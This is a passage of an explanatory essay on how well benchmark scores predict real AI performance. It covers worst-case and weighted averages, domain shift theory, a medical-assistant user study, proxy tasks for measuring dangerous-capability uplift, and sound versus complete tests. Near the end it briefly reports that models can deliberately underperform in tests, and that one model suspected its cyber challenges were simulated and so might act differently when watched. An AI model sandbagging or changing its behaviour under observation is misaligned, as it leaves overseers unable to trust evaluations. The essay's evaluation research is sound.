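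where μ(*Z*) is the average failure rate for cases with attributes *Z*. This equals the average of μ(*Z*) over the worst α of the data, which investors know as the conditional value at risk. Evaluators can see whether a model failed on one case, but not μ(*Z*) itself, so they first fit a model that predicts failure from the attributes. With complexity as the only attribute, the calculation for A and B is easy:

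| Smallest group considered | Complex requests in the worst group | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the benchmark | 20% | 82% | 78% |
| 50% | 40% | 74% | 76% |
| 33% | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 70% |

Li and colleagues suggest several ways to choose α. One is to use the size of a real group that the model must serve well. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the sample, so they set α to 5%. The choice also depends on how much data there is, since 5% of a 500-item benchmark is only 25 items.

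Another way is to start from the worst result the evaluator would accept and find the smallest group size for which the model still achieves it. If the company requires 70% success, A meets this requirement only for groups that make up at least 40% of the benchmark. B meets it for groups of any size, since it succeeds on 70% of requests even when all of them are complex. The company can compare A and B this way without knowing the real mix of requests.

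Worst cases can be too pessimistic because they may include distributions that would never occur. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. If testing policy can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. In their simple example, searching for the worst 20% subgroup produced the same absurd policy.

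Thams and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to name what might change, such as how often doctors order tests, and limit how far its odds can move. The support company could let the odds of a complex request rise or fall by a factor of up to four. Those odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, on the benchmark, so they could range from about 0.06 to 1, and the complex share from about 6% to 50%. A's worst-case success rate is then 70%. These scenarios are more believable, but if 60% of real requests turn out to be complex, the odds will have risen sixfold and A's true success rate will be 66%, below the calculated worst case.

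Developers also use worst cases to improve systems. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt that performs best under the worst distribution within a set distance of the evaluation data. The choice of distance matters here too, because a prompt that protects against unlikely distributions may do worse in ordinary use.

### An average over possible deployments

A worst-case score doesn't account for how likely each deployment is. If the company is willing to estimate those probabilities, it can use them to take a weighted average of the scores. Suppose its managers describe three ways customers might use the assistant.

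| Main use | Probability | Complex share | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 50% | 20% | 82% | 78% |
| A mixture | 30% | 40% | 74% | 76% |
| Complaints | 20% | 80% | 58% | 72% |
| Weighted average | | 38% | 74.8% | 76.2% |

B has the higher average, although A is better in the most likely deployment. A would score four points higher than B if customers mostly asked quick questions, but 14 points lower if they mostly complained. The average doesn't show these differences, so the company should publish the whole table. Readers who think complaints are more likely can then recalculate the average.

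A company that quotes only the benchmark score is in effect giving the benchmark's own mix a probability of 100%. That is harder to defend than using the managers' probabilities, even if the managers made them up.

An evaluator can also combine average and worst-case scores. Li and colleagues extend their method to a random minimum group size. If the company gives two thirds of the weight to the whole benchmark and one third to its worst 20%, A scores 71.3% and B scores 75.3%. This counts the hard cases more heavily than their share of the benchmark without letting them determine the whole score.

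### What unlabelled requests add

Before launch, the company might collect some real messages from its website's contact form. They are unlabelled, meaning nobody has worked out the right response to each one. They show what customers ask but not how often a model would answer correctly.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed what such data can and can't establish. Their theory covers classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, so suppose the company also has a program that marks messages as urgent or not urgent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

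real error ≤ benchmark error + ½*D* + 4√((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ *m*) + λ.

| Term | Meaning | Needs labels from real use? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | How often the classifier is wrong on the benchmark's distribution | No |
| ½*D* | How different the two samples of messages look to this type of classifier | No |
| Square-root term | Allowance for chance, given *m* messages from each source and classifiers of complexity *v* | No |
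| λ | The lowest combined error, on the benchmark and in real use, of any single classifier of this type | Yes |

Any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree on some share of benchmark messages and some share of real ones. ½*D* is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. If the program is wrong on 10% of the benchmark, ½*D* is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, then its error on real messages is at most 30%, plus the allowance for chance.

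λ is the term that the company can't estimate without labels. Suppose the benchmark's authors treated late parcels as not urgent, but the company's customers need an answer the same day. The messages could be word for word the same in both places, so *D* would be 0. If 30% of messages are about late parcels, any classifier that is right about them on the benchmark is wrong about them in use, and λ is at least 0.3. Collecting a million more messages would not reveal this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, where more unlabelled data gives a better estimate of the mix of inputs but doesn't show how those inputs relate to the right answers.

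The inequality is more useful for understanding the problem than for calculating a score. The allowance for chance alone is 0.57 for a very simple type of classifier (*v* = 10) with 10,000 messages from each source and 95% confidence, and modern neural networks are far more complex. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), later results keep the same overall form, with a benchmark error, a distance between the inputs and a term that usually needs some labelled target data.

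With an extra assumption, unlabelled messages can give an estimate instead of a limit. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that two common assumptions can give different answers from the same data. For example, suppose the program marks a message as urgent if it contains the word "now". Half the benchmark's messages are urgent. The word appears in 60% of the urgent ones and 10% of the others, so the program is wrong on 25% of the benchmark. The word appears in 35% of the benchmark's messages but 50% of the real ones.

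- Under **covariate shift**, a message with the word is as likely to be urgent as it was on the benchmark, and so is a message without it. The program's error falls to 22.5%.
- Under **label shift**, urgent messages contain the word as often as before, but more messages are urgent (80%). The program's error rises to 34%.

The real messages fit both explanations equally well, so the company has to decide which is more plausible. If customers have only started wording their messages more impatiently, neither assumption is right.

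Garg and colleagues also offer a practical way to estimate a model's real accuracy from its confidence. If the model gets 75% of benchmark items right, the evaluator finds the confidence level that it exceeds on 75% of them. The share of real items above that level is the estimate of its accuracy on real items. In tests mostly on images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They stress that every such method, including theirs, must fail for some kinds of change. For example, a model that is confidently wrong about late parcels would get a high estimate.

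### A fall from 95% to 34% in healthcare

Even labelled requests may not be enough to score fidelity if success depends on what people do with the answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what care they needed. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

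When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to explain the drop from 94.9% by removing the benchmark's assumptions one at a time.

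| Condition | Success rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query and include all the information | 95% | |
| Patients write a single query | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

They attribute the first 31 points to task assumptions, which an evaluator can test from conversations alone. The other 30 come from outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the model's advice. A benchmark with perfectly realistic conversations would therefore have closed only about half the gap.

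The even split is less certain than it looks. Raman and colleagues calculated the 30 points as the remainder after the two task assumptions, so they would include the effect of any task assumption that the analysis missed. Within the 31 points, the split between query writing and conversation also depends on which one the analyst removes first. In the trial, the models also mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations with participants, an average of about 69%. Using 69% instead of 64% would assign about 26 points to the task and 34 to the outcome.

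The size of the gap also depends on the question. When choosing the right kind of care, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, so the gap was about 12 points instead of 60. The participants were not actually ill, and the models were those available in 2024, so neither gap is a good estimate for patients using a current model. Raman and colleagues present their analysis as an illustration and say its numbers may not generalise.

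The trial does give strong evidence that the outcome stage can matter. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were not much better at picking the right ones. Testing with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem, because they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

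For the support company, the outcome stage would measure whether the customer's problem goes away. A might give correct instructions for resetting a router that half of customers can't follow. Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages. The evaluator first lists the benchmark's assumptions, then uses a small sample of real conversations to test the ones about the task, and only then runs a study or trial to test the most important ones about outcomes. Nobody has yet tested their proposed form for listing assumptions, the BenchmarkCard, in practice.

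### When use begins or changes

Once the assistant is running, the company can use Bayes' rule to revise the managers' probabilities. If six of the first ten requests are complex, it multiplies each possible deployment's probability by how likely that deployment was to produce this result, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Main use | Before | After ten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 50% | 5% |
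| A mixture | 30% | 62% |
| Complaints | 20% | 33% |
| Average success of A | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Average success of B | 76.2% | 74.8% |

Ten requests are enough to make the quick-questions deployment very unlikely. But if the true share of complex requests is 60%, which isn't on the list, more data will eventually make the company almost certain that the share is 40%, the closest match by this rule. The company would then overstate A's success by eight points. It should therefore allow for every share between 0% and 100%, not just three.

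Revising a belief about rare failures takes far more data. Kaur calculates how much finding no harm in testing should change the odds that a model produces harm once in a thousand replies rather than once in two thousand. After 520 tests without harm, the odds are still 0.77 times what they were. Reducing them tenfold takes about 4,600 such tests.

As logs accumulate, the company can also measure the benchmark's distance from real use directly. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a margin of error for a total variation distance based on samples. Because the company knows its benchmark's exact mix, only the logs add uncertainty. With *k* categories and *n* randomly chosen requests, the margin at 95% confidence is

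½ × (√(*k* ÷ *n*) + √(2 ln 40 ÷ *n*)).

For two categories, the formula gives a margin of 0.21 with 100 requests and 0.07 with 1,000. For 50 categories and 1,000 requests, the margin is 0.15, so the company should start with a few broad categories and divide them as the logs grow. The formula is cautious. For two categories, an ordinary margin for a percentage would be about half as wide. Both methods require a random sample of the use that the company wants to describe. The first week's customers may be unusually keen on new technology, in which case their requests would be a poor guide to the following year.

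Employees can label some of the logged requests, which gives the company its first direct evidence of success in use. With only a few labels, it may do better to combine them with the benchmark than to rely on either alone. Ben-David and colleagues do this when training classifiers by minimising

α × (error on real cases) + (1 − α) × (error on benchmark cases).

The best α is larger when there are more real labels or the benchmark is further from real use. Similarly, if A succeeds on 50% of the benchmark's complex requests and 40% of the first 50 real ones, the company might start with an estimate of 45% and move it towards the success rate on real requests as more labels arrive.

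The score can go out of date again if use changes. If customers start sending photographs, the company can treat them as requests missing from the benchmark, but it now knows their share from the logs. If photographs are 10% of requests, the range for overall success is ten points wide until employees label some of them. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes an automatic warning for classifiers that uses unlabelled data to check whether estimated accuracy has moved more than a chosen margin from test accuracy. This warning can't detect every change, for the reason Garg and colleagues give.

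When the company changes the model instead, its record of what customers ask remains useful, but its record of successes describes only the old model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) reuses part of such a record. It takes a randomised trial of several models and calculates upper and lower limits on the results of a new model outside the trial, partly from cases where the new model makes the same prediction as a model in the trial. The less the new model agrees with those models, the less can be inferred about it from the trial.

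The company can decide in advance which changes should prompt a new score. A rise in the complex share from 60% to 70% would lower A's expected success by four points and B's by one, but B would remain the better model. A fall to 30% would make A the better model, so the company should set its alert at one third.

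## How can fidelity be scored when the target task cannot be run?

A safety tester who wants to know whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon knows what the target task is, but nobody can ever run it. The tester therefore can't measure predictive agreement, because there will be no results from the target to compare with the substitute's. By contrast, a company that doesn't know what its customers will ask can find out by launching its assistant.

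Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to score substitutes for such tasks. They want to measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools such as web search already allow:

uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it.

If people with a search engine average 20 points on a task and people who also have the model average 50, the uplift is 50/20, or 2.5. If nobody can do the task without the model but some people can with it, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. Since participants can't attempt a dangerous task, they attempt a safe one instead, called a proxy task.

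### Safe and dangerous tasks on one map

To choose a proxy, the tester scores every task from 0 to 1 on each of the same properties and calculates how similar the tasks are. The tester then checks whether results on the proxy predict results on other safe tasks within a stated range of similarity before extending the finding to the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, meaning that the squared error on tasks not used to build the forecast is more than 25% smaller than if the tester had always predicted the average. This is a lenient threshold, since a 25% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 13%.

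Their example compares a harmless biology task with a dangerous one on 18 properties: four about thinking, six about specialist knowledge, four about resources and four about risk. The tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the first 14 properties, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on each of the four risk properties. Their cosine similarity, the measure used earlier to compare computer programs, is 0.99 for the first 14 properties and 0.65 for the risk properties.

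A safe proxy has to differ from its target in risk, so the tester must decide whether risk affects uplift. For example, a model's advice could be worth more to someone who can't ask colleagues because they have to avoid detection.

Instead of the cosine, the example uses a formula with a weight *w* for each property:

similarity = Σ *wxy* ÷ (Σ *wx* × Σ *wy*),

where *x* and *y* are the two tasks' scores. This formula has a flaw: doubling every weight halves the result. For the two biology tasks, it gives 1.08 if the weights are equal and add up to 1, and 0.06 if every weight is 1. The published figure is 0.78, from weights chosen for biosecurity. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the details of their framework still need to be worked out, and a tester would do better to use the cosine.

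They then convert the similarity of 0.78 into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The conversion uses numbers that are only illustrative, and it would give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance. Real numbers would have to come from experiments. The suggested procedure measures uplift on both the proxy and its target, which is impossible for the tasks of most concern, so the experiments would need pairs of safe tasks, with one task in each pair standing in for the target.

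The appendix also sets a lower threshold than the main text, accepting a correlation of 0.25 (an *R*² of about 0.06). Researchers would still need about 62 pairs of tasks, or up to 124 experiments with human participants, to distinguish that correlation from zero with 95% confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, four of which do not report how many people took part.

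### Forecasting five new tasks

The map comes from research on teamwork. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict when groups do better than individuals. They took 24 properties from earlier task classifications, such as whether a task has an objectively correct answer and how much creative thinking it needs. A panel of 121 trained online workers rated 102 tasks from published experiments on 23 of these properties, and the researchers rated the tasks on the last one themselves.

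In the experiment for *The Task Space*, 1,231 people worked on 20 of the tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results from 15 tasks and used it to forecast how much better or worse groups would do on the other five. The table shows the forecasts' typical error.

| Forecast based on | Group compared with its best individual | Group compared with a random individual |
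|---|---|---|
| The average of the first 15 tasks | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |
| A traditional list of task types | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| All 24 properties | 0.28 | 0.58 |

With all 24 properties, the out-of-sample *R*² is roughly 0.4 to 0.5, well above 0.25. This is good evidence that a map of tasks can predict results on tasks the model has not seen. But there were only five unseen tasks, and the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling results from those same five, so the margins are a poor guide to how a sixth would turn out.

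All 20 tasks were also short, self-contained laboratory tasks that people can do with little training, whereas dangerous tasks may take months and require specialists. Hu and colleagues expect the map can be extended to specialised work in real organisations, but caution that this will not be trivial. They also predicted the advantage of working in a group, which may depend on different properties from the advantage of using an AI model.

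When the target task can't be run, it is especially hard to detect that a map of task properties has left out one that matters. Making words from letters and writing advertisements are both creative tasks, but groups beat their best individual only at making words. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to how easily people can check the answer, since anyone can confirm that a word is valid, but it is hard to tell in advance whether an advertisement will attract clicks. If their map had recorded creativity but not ease of checking, the two tasks would have looked alike. The researchers could have discovered the omission from the different results, but they couldn't get such results for a task that is too dangerous to run.

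### Beyond the hardest safe task

Suppose a tester measures uplift on three safe tasks, each requiring more expertise than the last, and the dangerous task requires more expertise than any of them.

| Task | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, little expertise | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Safe, some expertise | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Safe, considerable expertise | 10% | 40% | 4 |
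| Dangerous, if both trends continue | 0% | 30% | infinite |
| Dangerous, if the model lacks the practical knowledge | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The safe results fit both of the last two rows, so the model could be a serious danger or no help at all. More participants would make the first three rows more precise but would not show which of the last two is right.

The tester can at least measure how quickly forecasts get worse as tasks become less like the ones used to make them. The tester would set aside the safe tasks most like the dangerous one, rather than a random selection, and predict their results from the rest. If the errors grow quickly even among safe tasks, there is little reason to trust a forecast for the dangerous task, which differs even more. Small errors would make the forecast more credible, but the dangerous task could still involve an obstacle that no safe task has. The tester should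 therefore report a range of plausible uplifts, as the support company did when it didn't know its mix of requests.

### Judging a chemical by its relatives

Toxicologists have to make similar judgements about chemicals. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, companies must provide safety data on their products but are also expected to avoid unnecessary animal tests. Many therefore use read-across, which predicts the properties of an untested chemical from tests on similar ones. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assesses these predictions.

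ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) defines read-across as interpolation within a group of chemicals. In an invented example, three related chemicals have chains of 4, 6 and 10 carbon atoms and become harmful at doses of 100, 80 and 40 milligrams. A company could reasonably predict that a relative with 8 carbon atoms becomes harmful at about 60 milligrams. Extending the same line to 14 carbon atoms gives a harmful dose of zero, which is absurd. Predicting performance on a dangerous task from results on safe, less demanding ones is more like the prediction for 14 carbon atoms than the one for 8.

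ECHA requires the chemicals to have similar structures, and the company must also explain why the prediction should hold. The explanation can be that the body turns both chemicals into the same compound, which causes the effect, or that the chemicals remain different but act in the same way. The company must also explain why the differences between the chemicals don't matter, or why they change the effect in a regular pattern. The uplift proposal has no equivalent requirement, though Vaccaro and colleagues separately call for theories of how AI assistance improves people's performance.

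An expert at ECHA then grades each part of the argument from 5 to 1. One part covers whether the company has properly identified the tested chemical and its impurities.

| Grade | ECHA's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 5 | Acceptable with high confidence |
| 4 | Acceptable with medium confidence |
| 3 | Acceptable with just sufficient confidence |
| 2 | Not acceptable in its current form |
| 1 | Not acceptable |

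A report for the Nordic Council of Ministers applies the framework to isobutylparaben, for which the predicted harm was to sperm quality in rats exposed around birth. It gives the identification of the tested chemicals the top grade. But ECHA has rejected some companies' read-across cases, and problems with identifying the substance were among the main reasons.

The grades measure confidence in an argument, so a 5 does not mean the prediction has a particular chance of being right. ECHA also judges only the documents the company submits and does no research to fill the gaps. Error rates have to come from predictions that somebody can check, as in Mansouri and Arai's toxicity study, although its predictions came from other test results rather than chemical structure.

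An AI tester could borrow the format. The tester might argue that a safe task and a dangerous one both require a person to work out why a procedure failed, and that the model helps by explaining the failure. A second expert would then grade that argument, the match in required knowledge, and the likely effect of any step found only in the dangerous task. ECHA assesses each predicted property separately, and doing the same would be useful here because a proxy for planning an attack may be a poor proxy for carrying it out.

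Companies can also use read-across to predict a worst case by choosing a tested chemical that they have good reason to think is more harmful than the untested one. The prediction may overstate the harm but should not understate it. Similarly, a tester could choose a safe task on which the model should help more than on the dangerous one. Low uplift on the safe task would be reassuring, but high uplift would not show that the model is dangerous.

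### Passing and failing give different information

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines two properties that determine what a test result shows. A test is sound if everything that passes it also meets the real goal. It is complete if everything that meets the real goal also passes. In Sunehag's example, a program has to give the right answer for every input, but the test checks only some of them. Any correct program will pass, so the test is complete. But a program that only stores the tested answers will pass too, so the test isn't sound.

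Sunehag's definitions concern a single output, such as a program, but the same reasoning applies to whole AI systems. Suppose the target task is breaking into a well-defended computer network, and 10 out of 100 systems could do it. A tester could use an easier simulated network with no defenders, or a harder one with stronger defences than the real network. The following results for the two tests are invented.

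| Simulated network | Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is capable | Chance that a system that fails is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (complete) | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0% |
| Harder (sound) | 4 | 0 | 100% | 6% |

Failing the easier test rules out the capability, while passing it leaves the question open. Passing the harder test proves the capability, but some capable systems fail. In general,

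share that pass − share that are capable = false passes − false fails.

A sound test has no false passes, so its pass rate can't be higher than the true share of capable systems. A complete test has no false fails, so its pass rate can't be lower than that share. If 4% of systems passed the sound test and 40% passed the complete one, the tester would know, without running the target task, that between 4% and 40% of the systems are capable of it.

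The tester can't confirm from results that a test is sound or complete, because that would require running the target task, so they have to argue it from the differences between the test and the target. For example, removing the defenders makes a network easier to attack, so it is reasonable to assume that a system capable of the real attack would pass. But if the tester also allows only one hour where a real attacker would have weeks, the test is easier in one way and harder in another, and neither a pass nor a fail shows whether the system could carry out the real attack.

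A failure is also evidence that a system can't do a task only if the system had enough time and help and was trying to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform in tests, and if they do, even a complete test cannot rule out a danger.

Some differences between a test and deployment distort the result in an unknown direction. For example, GPT-6 Astra suspected that the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity challenges were simulated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought no real system would suffer, or less readily because it suspected that someone was watching. Until the Institute knows which, Astra's attack rate in those challenges cannot be treated as an upper or lower limit on how often it would attack in a real setting.
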